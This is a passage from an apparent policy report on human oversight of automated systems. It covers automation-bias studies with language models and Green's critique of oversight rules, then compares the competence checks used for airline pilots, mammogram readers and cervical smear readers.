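An organisation can also put the warning on the screen so that users don't have to remember it. The Lahore team designed a second trial to test this with ChatGPT-5.1, registered by Lahore University of Management Sciences as *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. The trial requires physicians to have at least ten hours of training in using a language model. They all evaluate six cases with recommendations, half of which contain deliberate, clinically significant errors. The control group sees the recommendations in the usual format. The other group first sees ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets, and then a coloured confidence signal beside each recommendation, with red for low confidence.

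As of 31 March 2026, the registry listed the trial as recruiting, with a target of 50 physicians, and gave no results. One advantage over the first trial is that both groups face the same errors, so any difference between them comes from the cues. The trial cannot separate the effect of the accuracy figure from that of the coloured signals, because the same physicians see both. Since all participants have had training, it can test whether cues add anything to a course, but not whether the course itself works.

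The registered question concerns the acceptance of wrong recommendations, but the three correct ones are just as important because the cues might also lead physicians to reject good advice. The effect of the cues also depends on how well the colours match the errors. Suppose a system gives 100 recommendations, ten of them wrong, and marks eight of the wrong ones and nine of the right ones in red. A physician who examines only the 17 red recommendations can catch at most eight errors. The other two carry a reassuring colour, and she may check them less carefully than she would with no signal. A cue meant to prevent commission errors can therefore cause something close to an omission error.

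Explanations meant to help an overseer find an AI's mistakes can also make those mistakes more convincing. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and crowd workers received AI suggestions while making judgements about teaching. When a wrong suggestion appeared as a bare label, the tutors answered wrongly 66% of the time and the crowd workers 75.5%. Adding the AI's written reasoning increased over-reliance, while highlighting parts of the text had no notable effect. When participants saw only the reasoning, the tutors did not do significantly better than the crowd workers.

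*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, in which Columbia University's Department of Biomedical Informatics describes its research, reports that people deferred more to an AI's recommendation when they saw it before forming their own judgement. Both physicians and laypeople did this, and deference was particularly strong when explanations were shown first. Requiring overseers to record their view before seeing the recommendation is therefore a reasonable precaution, though it takes time on every case, including the great majority in which the system is right.

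Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tried a different arrangement with 192 people recruited online, who answered hard questions with the help of a model that was right 75% of the time. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This improved their accuracy when the model was wrong, but not overall. Because the model was right three times as often as it was wrong, a loss of one percentage point in accuracy when it was right would cancel a gain of three points when it was wrong.

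In Recchia's second study, participants could check the model's answers by searching online. They became more confident in those answers, even when the answers were wrong. A rule that gives an overseer time to investigate does not ensure that she will look for evidence against the recommendation.

### Green's argument that people cannot do the job

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policy documents, 23 of them proposed or enacted laws. In Green's account, such policies let a government use an algorithm on condition that a person oversees its individual decisions. He argues that this condition provides a false sense of security, because most research suggests that people cannot reliably do what the policies expect of them. He also argues that it makes flawed algorithms acceptable and lets agencies and vendors shift blame for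 harm to junior staff, much as in Elish's moral crumple zones.

Green would require an agency to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, and to present evidence that the proposed form of oversight works and that the algorithm improves human decisions. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. Green does not conclude that governments should let algorithms decide alone. Walter (2023) also calls for proof, recommending in a policy brief on the AI Act that human monitors be used only where they are shown to prevent harm in the case at hand.

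The training experiments give Green considerable support. The best-instructed students in Skitka's study still followed 43% of the wrong directives, even though the correct information was on their screens. The obvious reply is that an organisation can change more than overseers' knowledge. It can also choose different overseers, give them more time or redesign the interface.

Some evidence supports choosing overseers with relevant expertise. Much of the research with the most discouraging results used participants who knew little about the task and had no reason to care about it. Ziadeh and Knoche found that five of the studies that detected automation bias had recruited online workers, who are paid to finish quickly, for tasks such as predicting whether a stranger would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias used domain experts on tasks from their own field, and three others with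 experts and realistic tasks found only weak evidence of it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a simulation in which a higher level of training had a very large protective effect (odds ratio 0.09), but the sample was very small, with only 20 radiology residents.

Choosing overseers for their professional experience does not reliably prevent automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong suggestions cut the accuracy of moderately experienced readers from 81.3% to 24.8%. This was barely better than the beginners' result, so an employer would have gained almost nothing by requiring "some experience". Experts also differ from novices in more than knowledge, so these comparisons do not show that teaching novices the same material would make them equally resistant.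 There may also be fewer suitable experts in future. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed earlier, more optimistic results and found that those results probably depended on people knowing things that the model did not, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

The experimental evidence for reducing workload is weaker than common sense suggests. According to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Green has cited overseers' tight schedules and heavy caseloads as a reason for failure, which suggests a problem an employer could fix. In a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, participants corrected fewer of an AI's mistakes when each correction took extra effort. But Rosbach and colleagues note that some studies find people rely more on automation under time pressure, while others find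 they rely on it less. An officer with 20 seconds for each file cannot read it, but allowing ten minutes does not guarantee that the officer will catch the error.

Employers might also try to make overseers care more about being right. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes a study in which participants consulted a model that was usually wrong on the questions. Paying them for accuracy raised it from 9% to 16%, still below the 27% reached by people without AI. In an experiment with professional airline pilots, Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but this finding came from a post hoc analysis and may be more useful for deciding which pilots to hire than how to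 manage them.

Of these alternatives, changes to the interface have the best experimental support, because researchers can assign them at random. They also provide the clearest evidence that a remedy can backfire, as written explanations did for the tutors.

The reply therefore shows that "cannot" is too strong. People often fail to catch a system's errors under the conditions in which researchers and employers place them, but some of those conditions can change. The reply weakens Green's proposal much less. If success depends on who the overseer is, what she sees first and how the system fails, then a general assurance that trained staff will review the output is worth little, and an agency does need evidence about its own oversight arrangement.

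Such evidence need not be very expensive. Suppose an agency wants to test whether a course reduces the share of wrong recommendations that its officers follow from 64% to 43%, the change in Skitka's experiment. It would need about 85 wrong recommendations in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and somewhat more because some officers are more careful than others. The agency would also have to include sound recommendations and repeat the test months later.

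A harder problem for Green is an algorithm that improves decisions even though its overseers are poor at catching its errors. Skitka's students responded correctly to about 89 of 100 events with the aid and 84 without it, even though they missed far more of the events that the aid failed to announce. A rule that demanded proof of effective oversight would have kept the aid out of use, and the students would have lost those five correct responses. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on what the missed events were. For example, sorting five more claims correctly would not make up for wrongly taking away one person's disability benefit.

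## Airline pilots: recurrent checks and manual flying skill

Green wants governments to show that human oversight works before they rely on it. Airlines already must produce such evidence for each captain. On a modern airliner, the captain spends most of the flight supervising an autopilot, which steers the aircraft, and an autothrottle, which sets the engine power. She must take over when they fail or do something she did not intend. She may not carry passengers unless an examiner has recently watched her fly to a set standard.

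### A captain's year under US rules

Part 121 of the US aviation regulations governs airlines, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) enforces it. The Code of Federal Regulations sets out most of what an airline captain must do to keep flying after passing a proficiency check. Its continuously updated online edition, the eCFR, gives the current rules on training, simulators and examiners.

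| Requirement | Interval | Who tests or teaches her | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proficiency check | 12 months | Check pilot or FAA | Aircraft or approved simulator |
| Another proficiency check, or a simulator course | 6 months | Check pilot or FAA; an instructor for the course | Aircraft or simulator; simulator for the course |
| Line check | 12 months | Check pilot | An ordinary flight |
| Three takeoffs and landings | 90 days | Nobody | Aircraft or simulator |
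| Ground training, normally 24 hours for jets, with a quiz or other review | 12 months | Instructor | Usually a classroom |
| Hand-flying at low speed, without reliable airspeed, and on departure and arrival; recovery from upsets and full stalls | 24 months | Instructor | Advanced simulator |
| Recovery from a bounced landing | 36 months | Instructor | Advanced simulator |

The simulator course that can replace her July check gives her at least four hours at the controls. It either rehearses the manoeuvres of the proficiency check or takes a complete crew through two realistic flights. If she takes the course, only the examiner who conducts her line check has to see her fly between one January and the next. A first officer, the second pilot, can meet the recurring requirements with simulator courses alone, despite also having to monitor the automation and the captain.

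The rule on landings is easier to meet, since about a dozen a year are enough and they can be done in a simulator. According to the eCFR's *§ 121.439 Pilot qualification*, a captain who does not meet the rule has to make three takeoffs and landings under a check pilot's supervision. One takeoff must include a simulated engine failure, and one landing must follow an instrument approach in the lowest visibility the airline is approved for.

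Training in upsets and hand-flying is the newest part of the cycle. The FAA adopted it in 2013, and airlines had until 2019 to comply. As of mid-2026, the eCFR's *§ 121.423 Pilots* and the rule on landings show no amendments since June 2024. Many large US airlines instead follow the Advanced Qualification Program, an FAA-approved alternative with its own schedule.

### Who examines her, and to what standard

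The examiner is usually a check pilot, an experienced pilot who normally works for the same airline and has FAA approval to test others. The FAA's *Removal of Check Pilot Medical Certificate Requirement* (2024) describes the role as ensuring that pilots meet the standard before they leave training and continue to meet it in service.

Check pilots need training in how to conduct a check and how to recognise that a pilot's training was insufficient. Every 24 months, each must conduct a check or supervise a pilot while an FAA inspector or an examiner employed by the airline observes. An airline short of captains has a reason to want its pilots to pass, and the regulator need not be present for most of the tests.

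The Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix F to Part 121* lists the manoeuvres for the check. The captain answers questions about the aircraft's systems, inspects the aircraft and taxis to the runway. She takes off with an engine failing just after the aircraft is going too fast to stop on the runway. She flies at least one instrument approach by hand with an engine out, abandons at least two approaches, and lands with half the engine power gone. She also makes steep turns at 45 degrees of bank and recovers from the first signs of a stall, a sudden loss of lift usually caused by flying too slowly. The examiner adds as many emergencies, such as a fire or a loss of cabin pressure, as he needs to judge her knowledge. If the captain is already qualified on the aircraft, he can waive the steep turns and two of the three stall recoveries.

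Appendix F sets few numerical tolerances. It requires "proper control" of speed, direction and altitude, in accordance with the aircraft's manual and the airline's procedures, and good judgement throughout. For some manoeuvres, the FAA discourages a fixed limit. *AC 120-109A*, its guidance on stall training, advises examiners not to set a maximum loss of altitude for recovering from an impending stall, because too many variables affect it. A fixed limit might also tempt a pilot to pull the nose up too early, which is the wrong response to a stall. Without a fixed limit, however, two examiners may grade the same recovery differently.

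The captain takes her test in a simulator that closely copies the system she oversees. The FAA must approve each simulator for a particular type of aircraft and for each manoeuvre. Staff must test it every day before use and log every defect, and the operator must modify it when changes to the real aircraft affect how the aircraft performs.

If the captain fails a manoeuvre, the examiner can give her extra training during the check and let her repeat it. If she still cannot perform satisfactorily, the airline may not use her until she passes a proficiency check. The AI Act does not require overseers to take a test, so it has no equivalent sanction for them.

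### The European cycle and evidence-based training

The corresponding EU rule is ORO.FC.230, which the United Kingdom kept after leaving the EU, though it has since reworded its copy. Under the UK CAA's *ORO.FC.230 Recurrent training and checking*, a proficiency check is valid for six months and a line check for twelve. A captain therefore takes two proficiency checks a year and, unlike in the United States, cannot replace one with a course. The UK CAA's *AMC1 ORO.FC.230 Recurrent training and checking* adds that the training programme should cover every major system failure over three years.

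European regulators also allow evidence-based training as an alternative. The airline builds scenarios around problems that crews of each generation of aircraft have met in practice, rather than repeating a fixed list of manoeuvres, and examiners grade the competencies that pilots show in handling them. *AMC7 ORO.FC232 EBT programme assessment and training topics*, from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), allows airlines to develop their own scenarios and map the competencies that each one tests. EASA provides no topics for the oldest jets, because few still fly and suitable simulators are lacking, so their operators cannot use the method.

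Airlines can also adopt the method in part. The UK CAA's *GM1 ORO.FC.230(a);(b);(f) Recurrent training and checking* describes a "mixed" programme that devotes some recurrent training and testing to evidence-based scenarios and includes the proficiency checks.

A scenario can test things that a list of manoeuvres leaves out, such as whether a pilot notices that the autopilot has changed mode. But grading awareness takes more judgement than checking whether the pilot held altitude, so the result depends more on the examiner.

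A pilot supervising an AI system in the cockpit would probably come under rules like these rather than Article 26 of the AI Act.

### What the checks left out: Asiana flight 214

Most of the failures in Appendix F are obvious when they happen. An engine failure makes the aircraft swing to one side, and a fire sets off an alarm. The examiner can ask the captain to demonstrate the autopilot, or make her navigation equipment fail. But no item requires him to change an autopilot setting without telling her and see how long she takes to notice. A captain can therefore pass without showing that she would avoid an omission error.

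On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777, struck a seawall short of the runway at San Francisco, and three passengers died. The captain at the controls was experienced but new to the 777, and an instructor captain sat beside him. They expected the autothrottle to maintain their speed on the approach, but their earlier selections had left it in a mode that did not do this. The aircraft slowed far below its target speed before they reacted.

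US accident investigators concluded that the crew misunderstood the automation, monitored the speed poorly and let it fall, and responded badly when they needed to abandon the landing. Their instruments showed the correct speed throughout. They held licences, had passed their earlier checks and were flying with an instructor, but no alarm warned them early enough that the autothrottle was no longer doing what they assumed.

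Asiana is a South Korean airline, so the accident was not a direct test of the American checks. But the following month, an aircraft flown by the US cargo carrier UPS crashed at Birmingham, Alabama, and investigators found that both pilots had failed to monitor their altitude on the final approach.

### Which flying skills last

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested how years of supervising automation affect pilots' own ability. They recruited 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines, seven captains and nine first officers, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours. Each spent about five hours in a highly realistic simulator at NASA. A second pilot carried out routine tasks on request but, unlike a real colleague, did not point out mistakes or suggest solutions.

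The pilots flew some phases on autopilot, some by hand while following the flight director (a display that shows which control movements to make), and some by hand using only the basic instruments. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised with all these aids off. Even so, their physical skills had lasted fairly well. On arrival, they strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed in 8% of cases on autopilot, 23% by hand with the flight director, and 15% by hand without it. These differences were not statistically significant.

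The pilots did worst when they abandoned an approach while flying by hand with the flight director and autothrottle on. They missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds, compared with 2 of 32 when they used only the basic instruments. A similar pattern on arrival led Casner and colleagues to suspect that pilots may not fully understand the autothrottle when they use it without the autopilot. The Asiana crew had misjudged their autothrottle in the same kind of mix of manual and automatic flight.

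The pilots' thinking skills had declined much more. The researchers took away the flight management computer, which follows the planned route and shows the aircraft's position on a map, and asked the pilots to navigate by radio beacons. All 16 had trained in this, but none still practised it.

| Navigating without the computer | Pilots who made the error |
|---|---|
| Could not reach the beacon | 1 of 16 |
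| Failed to set the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Misjudged the point at which to abandon the approach | 7 of 16 |
| Descended below the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Flew the wrong heading after abandoning the approach | 6 of 16 |

Only one pilot made no errors. The pilots still knew how to operate the equipment, but they often lost track of where they were and what came next.

The researchers also disabled the automatic warnings and made three instruments fail in turn. Nearly all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but they did not always act on it. When the altimeter lagged, all 16 remarked on the problem, but only 11 checked the other altimeters, and 12 drifted more than 300 feet from their altitude. When every airspeed reading in the cockpit became false, 15 of the 16 slowed until the stall warning went off. At the first warning, 14 lowered the nose, but only five added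 power. Half of the pilots set off the warning four times or more.

Pilots who said they practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's recurrent training did no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines may rehearse only a few familiar failures. The result is discouraging for any rule that counts training sessions, although a comparison of 16 pilots could easily miss a moderate benefit.

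About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Their minds were on something else 20% of the time with the navigation computer and 5% without it. Those whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues infer that whether pilots keep their skills depends on whether they follow the flight mentally while the automation works. With so few pilots, however, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8, and the pilots whose minds wandered more may already have been weaker navigators.

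The study also tested each pilot only once, so it cannot show how skilled they were before they began to rely on automation. Casner and colleagues cite a 1971 study that partly fills this gap. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots' physical skills had survived well, but their memory for procedures and their ability to keep track of the flight had declined significantly.

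If this pattern holds, the rule that a captain must make three landings every 90 days mainly protects the skills that fade most slowly. No rule in her annual cycle measures how often she works out her position without the computer. The training introduced in 2019 covers false airspeed readings, which nearly all of Casner's pilots failed to handle, but it covers them only once every 24 months.

### What the regulator could not establish

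Members of Congress asked the US Transportation Department's inspector general to investigate whether the FAA was making sure pilots could monitor automation and still fly by hand. The resulting audit, *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), examined nine airlines randomly selected from 81.

The FAA set minimum heights for using the autopilot and required pilots to be proficient in every aircraft they flew, including its automated systems. But it had no effective process for assessing how well pilots monitored those systems. Only 5 of the 19 simulator training plans that the auditors reviewed explicitly mentioned monitoring. FAA inspectors told the auditors that they did not know how to assess it beyond listening for callouts, which are a pilot's spoken announcements of an action or a change. A pilot can make every callout at the right time without thinking about what it means.

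Eight of the nine airlines taught monitoring in their courses on cockpit teamwork. The auditors did not consider this enough, because such courses teach crews to share work but give little guidance on how to divide attention between tasks. Investigators had reached a similar conclusion after a 2009 crash near Buffalo, New York, involving an airline whose teamwork course had not taught active monitoring.

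The FAA knew even less about how much pilots flew by hand. Its officials estimated that pilots used automation 90% of the time, but they had no industry-wide data to support this. Only two of the nine airlines analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot. If the estimate was right, a pilot who flew 623 hours a year, the average in Casner's sample, would fly about 62 of them by hand.

None of the nine airlines' simulator programmes specified how much time pilots should spend on manual flying, and two airlines discouraged it in normal service. One of the two allowed it only in "low-threat" conditions, and its managers said their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in such conditions.

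Even the proficiency checks were a limited test of manual flying. An examiner told the auditors that most pilots "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" during a check, to reduce the risk of a mistake. The rules allowed this for many manoeuvres. This was a sensible use of the automation, but the examiner learned little about how the pilot would fly without it.

Pilots' own opinions were not a reliable guide to their manual flying skill. The audit describes a 2010 Flight Safety Foundation study that asked 30 experienced airline pilots to fly using only basic instruments. They averaged between 2.4 and 3.2, depending on the manoeuvre, on a five-point scale where 4 met the FAA's standard, although 80% had said they usually flew by hand below 10,000 feet.

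The inspector general recommended that the FAA define measures of monitoring that airlines could use to train and evaluate pilots, and develop standards for judging whether pilots had enough opportunity to practise manual flying. The FAA agreed to the standards but pointed to the training rule it had already adopted in 2013. It rejected the use of monitoring measures as a basis for training and offered guidance on monitoring duties instead. The inspector general found both replies insufficient and left both recommendations open.

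### Would a test of monitoring be practical?

The auditors mentioned checking whether pilots detect changes to the autopilot's settings as a way to measure monitoring. This would in effect put seeded errors into the simulator. The FAA had some reason to hesitate, because a short test of this kind is a poor measure of an individual pilot. If the examiner made five hidden changes and the captain had to catch them all, a captain who normally catches 80% of such changes would pass about one time in three, and one who normally catches 95% would fail nearly one time in four.

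A measure that is too imprecise to justify failing an individual captain can still be good enough to evaluate an airline's training, because results can be pooled across pilots. If 500 pilots each faced five hidden changes, the airline would have 2,500 results and could estimate its overall detection rate to within about two percentage points. It could then see whether a new course had helped, or whether pilots missed one type of change more than others.

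### What changed after the audit

The U.S. Congress' *FAA Extension, Safety, and Security Act of 2016* (2016) includes a section on managing cockpit automation. According to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Summary of proposed FAA extension to 9/30/16* (2016), the section requires the FAA to ensure that airlines properly train pilots to deal with failures in automated systems. AIN's *FAA Extension Targets Number Safety Security Issues* (2016), a trade press report, says the law also addressed manual flying and the monitoring of automation.

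In January 2017, the FAA issued the guidance it had promised the auditors, *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017), which covers the monitoring pilot's duties and how to train pilots in them. The new simulator training in hand-flying became compulsory in 2019. The realistic simulator course that can replace a check must now also let pilots demonstrate their monitoring.

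The fullest response is the FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), which treats manual flying, automation and monitoring as parts of one task. It makes every pilot on the crew responsible for knowing where the aircraft is going and being able to fly it there by hand. It advises airlines to encourage pilots to hand-fly whole departures and arrivals from time to time, and perhaps occasionally an entire flight, when the weather, traffic and workload allow. It warns against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. This is sensible for safety, because a quota could push a tired crew to switch off the autopilot in bad weather, but it leaves inspectors without a simple figure to check.

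The guidance on monitoring recommends training in how to manage attention, how to check whether the computer's output is plausible, and when to intervene. For example, the monitoring pilot first calls out that the aircraft is too high. If the pilot at the controls ignores two such calls, the monitoring pilot takes over and abandons the landing. An examiner can observe whether she does this, which is a better test than asking whether she was paying attention.

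Under the guidance, airlines should also look for procedures that interfere with monitoring. One airline found that a required passenger announcement at 10,000 feet distracted one pilot just when air traffic control was likely to issue new instructions. It dropped the announcement, which removed a distraction that training in vigilance would have left in place.

The FAA now recommends that examiners assess monitoring, as the auditors wanted. But the guidance is not binding, and airlines may comply with the regulations in other ways. As of February 2026, Appendix F still had no separate item for monitoring, so an examiner who meets only the legal minimum can test much the same things as before.

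### Why competence is easier to verify in a cockpit

Airline pilots have several advantages in training and testing that most overseers of AI systems lack. A simulator can present the same engine failure to every pilot without endangering anyone. Manufacturers and airlines have agreed on the right response in advance. The instruments also show at once whether the aircraft is at the correct speed and height, whereas a bank gets no such prompt feedback on its loan officers.

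The law also ties the result to a named pilot, who cannot fly for the airline until she passes. The record is therefore hard to ignore, and an inspector can easily check it against the list of who flew on a given day. Failure also has serious consequences for the pilot, which helps to explain why candidates use the autopilot.

These advantages are greatest for failures that someone has foreseen. According to the inspector general, a 2013 NASA study tested pilots on abnormal events, both as scripted in typical airline training and in less predictable circumstances closer to those of a real flight. It concluded that the responses pilots learn in training may not carry over well to real flights. *Flightpath Management* likewise warns that many required hand-flying exercises are well known and repetitive, and may not measure pilots' underlying skill. It suggests surprising pilots with tasks such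 as a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out, with no flight director, autothrottle or guidance from air traffic control.

A surprise in the simulator is only a partial remedy, because the pilot knows when her session is and expects something to go wrong. On a real flight, she may have seen the automation work perfectly for months. The line check is closer to normal conditions, but an examiner is on board. He also cannot introduce errors into the safety systems of an aircraft carrying passengers, whereas airport security managers can plant false threats among luggage.

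Flight data can fill some of the gap. Aircraft record their speed, height and autopilot use on every flight, with no examiner present, and the FAA encourages airlines to use such data to review their training and procedures. The recordings can show that a captain hand-flew only four approaches last year, or that her speed fell too low on one of them. But if the automation worked perfectly all year, airlines cannot tell from the recordings whether she was monitoring it.

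## Mammogram and cervical smear readers: minimum volumes and test sets

Mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast, stay on file, so a hospital can check years later what a radiologist missed. Flight recordings, by contrast, cannot show whether a pilot was paying attention. Readers in the English screening programme find about eight cancers in every 1,000 women, so they spend nearly all their time on normal images, much as a loan officer with a good system mostly sees sound recommendations. Readers of cervical smears, who search slides of cells for early signs of cancer, also see mostly normal samples.

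Regulators wrote most of the rules for mammogram and cervical smear readers before AI could do the same work. The rules therefore concern readers' own ability to judge an image, which they need to tell whether a machine is wrong.

| | US mammography | UK breast screening | US cervical smears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | At least 960 examinations in 24 months | At least 5,000 readings a year | At most 100 slides a day |
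| Test | None | 60 cases, twice a year | 10 slides, once a year |
| If she falls short | Supervised reading or more education | Review of her practice, advice or training | Retests, then a ban until she passes |
| Check on live work | Yearly audit of each physician | Yearly comparison of test and live results | Second reading of at least 10% of normal cases |

### How many mammograms are enough?

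The Code of Federal Regulations' *Quality standards* requires a US physician who reads mammograms to have interpreted at least 960 examinations in the previous 24 months and completed at least 15 education credits in the previous 36. If she falls below 960, she must read under a qualified colleague's direct supervision until she reaches 960 or has read 240 supervised cases, whichever comes first. A radiologist who has read 900 therefore needs 60 supervised readings, and one who has read 300 needs 240. Her employer must keep the records for annual inspections.

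A radiologist could reach 960 mammograms while missing most of the cancers, because the count measures practice, not accuracy. Mammograms that a colleague has already interpreted are also included.

The yearly audit is meant to catch such a reader. Each facility must calculate three figures for each physician: the share of women she recalled for more tests, the number of cancers she found per 1,000 women, and the share of her positive readings that turned out to be cancer. But the audit rule sets no minimum for any of these figures, and small numbers make them hard to interpret. A radiologist who reads 480 screening mammograms a year would find three or four cancers at the English rate. If she found only two, nobody could tell whether she had been careless or unlucky, because chance alone would produce two or fewer in more than a quarter of years.

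A test would give quicker evidence, but the US rules do not include one. When the Food and Drug Administration proposed the rules, it acknowledged in the Federal Register (1996) that there was no continuing competency test for reading mammograms. It presumably meant in the United States, since the British test scheme had already been running for several years.

The UK minimum is about ten times higher, at 5,000 readings a year. At least 1,500 of these must be first readings, because two people read every mammogram in the programme and the second reader can often see the first reader's opinion. Under the *Guidance on reporting breast images from home*, screening services should regularly audit whether each reader meets the minimum.

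The figure of 5,000 came from expert opinion. *Optimum screening mammography reading volumes* (2021) later tested it using the records of 759 English readers, who had examined 6.1 million women's mammograms in three years. The researchers estimated how results changed with the number of mammograms each person read.

| Mammograms read per year | Women recalled per 1,000 | Cancers found per 1,000 | Share of recalled women with cancer |
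|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 58 | 7.6 | 12.9% |
| 5,000 | 53 | 7.6 | 14.4% |
| 10,000 | 45 | 7.7 | 17.0% |

Readers who read more mammograms raised fewer false alarms but found no more cancers. Studies elsewhere mostly agree. In Quebec, radiologists who read at least 4,000 mammograms a year were 32% more accurate than those who read 500 to 999, almost entirely because they recalled fewer healthy women. A Norwegian study put the best range at 4,000 to 10,000 a year, and cancer detection may have fallen above that. However, a study of 37 Scottish readers found no difference by reading volume.

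None of this proves that reading more mammograms makes readers better. Screening services may give more work to readers who are already good, and the English study could not adjust for years of experience. Busy readers also have longer sessions, and there is some evidence that readers raise fewer false alarms as a session goes on. The English results are least certain at low volumes, so they are weak evidence on whether the US minimum is too low. One could plausibly defend a volume rule as a way to spare healthy women further tests, but the evidence gives little reason to expect it to prevent missed cancers.

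### The PERFORMS test sets

PERFORMS (Personal Performance in Mammographic Screening) tests whether British readers can find cancers that experts know are there. Chen, James and colleagues (2023), in *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance of breast screening*, describe participation as compulsory for all UK breast screening readers. The official guidance *Implementing remote image reading in the NHS Breast Screening Programme* also allows an equivalent scheme.

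Screening centres send in difficult cases, and a panel of ten experienced radiologists helps choose 60 of them for each set. Typically, about 35% show cancer confirmed by biopsy. Normal cases are confirmed by biopsy or at least three years of follow-up. A reader views the images at her own screening centre, records whether she would recall each woman, and learns at the end how her answers compare with the pathology results and the panel's opinion. When everyone has finished, PERFORMS also sends her an anonymous comparison with her peers. The organisers discourage trainees from taking part because the sets are designed to challenge people who read mammograms every day.

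The scheme compares readers with one another instead of setting a fixed pass mark. A reader is an "outlier" if her cancer detection, or a broader measure of her accuracy, is more than one and a half times the interquartile range below the 25th percentile. For example, if a quarter of readers find fewer than 70% of the cancers in a set and a quarter find more than 80%, the interquartile range is 10 points, so anyone who finds fewer than 55% is an outlier. Outliers may get a review of their practice, suggestions or more training.

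Unlike a fixed pass mark, this method adjusts when one set is harder than another. But it compares readers only with each other. If software gradually weakened everyone's unaided reading by the same amount, the threshold would fall too and the number of outliers would stay the same. The organisers would have to reuse old cases, or compare readers with the expert panel over time, to notice the decline.

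Because false alarms had been increasing, the organisers also added an optional set of cases in October 2021 to help readers recognise features that do not need a recall. As with the loan officer, flagging more cases is not enough to show competence.

### Do test scores predict results in practice?

Readers know that mistakes on a test set harm nobody and that about a third of the cases show cancer, compared with less than one in a hundred in a clinic. The test therefore measures how well they recognise cancer when they expect it, but is a weaker measure of their attention after a morning of normal images.

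*The relationship between mammography readers real-life performance and performance in a test-set* compared the PERFORMS scores of 452 English readers with their screening results from 2013 to 2016.

| Measure | Correlation between test and practice |
|---|---|
| Cancer detection rate | 0.18 |
| Recall rate | 0.15 |
| Share of recalled women with cancer | 0.26 |

These correlations are weak, although the researchers call them strong. A correlation of 0.18 means that test scores account for about 3% of the variation in how many cancers readers find in practice. Outliers on the test found fewer cancers in the clinic than other readers did, 7.2 per 1,000 women against 7.9. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, but many individual outliers must have been performing adequately in the clinic.

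The test may be better than these figures suggest, because the clinical results are unreliable. A reader in the study with the minimum of 4,500 first readings over three years would find about 32 cancers at the outliers' rate and 36 at the others' rate. Chance alone would typically move either number by about six, so even a test that measured ability perfectly could not predict the clinical results closely.

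A smaller study, *Test-set results can predict participants' development in breast-screen cancer detection*, looked at 41 readers around the year they first took a test set. Those who found more of the test cancers later improved more in practice (a correlation of 0.69), while those better at clearing normal cases improved less (−0.53). One possible reason is that some readers had become more willing to recall women, which finds more cancers but also causes more false alarms. With 41 readers, the first correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.8.

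A test set is more useful for finding readers who are far below standard. Michalopoulou reports the PERFORMS results of 110 readers in six countries, who on average found 73.6% of the cancers. Individual scores ranged from 0% to 100%, and about three readers scored extremely low. An employer would want to identify these readers without waiting three years for enough clinical data.

Under the UK's *Guidance for radiology and advanced radiographic practice*, readers take part in an external test scheme and compare the results with their real-life data every year. At their annual appraisal they should discuss their recall rate, the cancers they found and the cancers they missed but the other reader caught. A manager who sees a gap between a reader's test results and real-life data has a reason to look at the reader's workload or working conditions.

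### The yearly slide test

US law is strictest with people who read cervical smears. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) enforces federal rules for medical laboratories under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA). These rules require everyone who reads smears to pass a test at least once a year, including both the cytotechnologists who search the slides first and the pathologists, the doctors who confirm the abnormal ones. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Proficiency Testing by Specialty and Subspecialty* sets out what happens at each stage of the testing.

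| Stage | Test | If she scores below 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Annual test | 10 slides in up to 2 hours | She takes a second test within 45 days |
| Second test | 10 slides in up to 2 hours | She gets remedial training, and the laboratory re-examines every smear she reads until she passes |
| Third test | 20 slides in up to 4 hours | She stops reading smears until she has completed 35 hours of education and passed another 20-slide test |

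The test takes place at the laboratory, with or without notice. Each set includes at least one slide from each of four categories: unusable, normal or benign, low-grade abnormality, and high-grade abnormality or cancer. Three certified pathologists must agree on the answer for every slide, and a biopsy must confirm the abnormal ones. A bank would find it much harder to assemble loan files with answers this certain.

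A laboratory that lets someone skip the test or ignores a failure risks losing its permission to examine smears and its payments from Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programmes. Inspectors check individual scores. One *Statement of Deficiencies* (2024) records that a laboratory's technical supervisor had no passing score for 2022 and no longer worked there.

### What ten slides can prove

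A simplified version of the test, with ten equally weighted slides and a pass mark of nine, shows how much luck affects the result. A reader who is right 95% of the time has a 60% chance of getting all ten right and a 31% chance of getting exactly nine, so she fails about 9% of the time. A reader who is right 80% of the time has an 11% chance of getting all ten right and a 27% chance of getting exactly nine, so she passes about 38% of the time.

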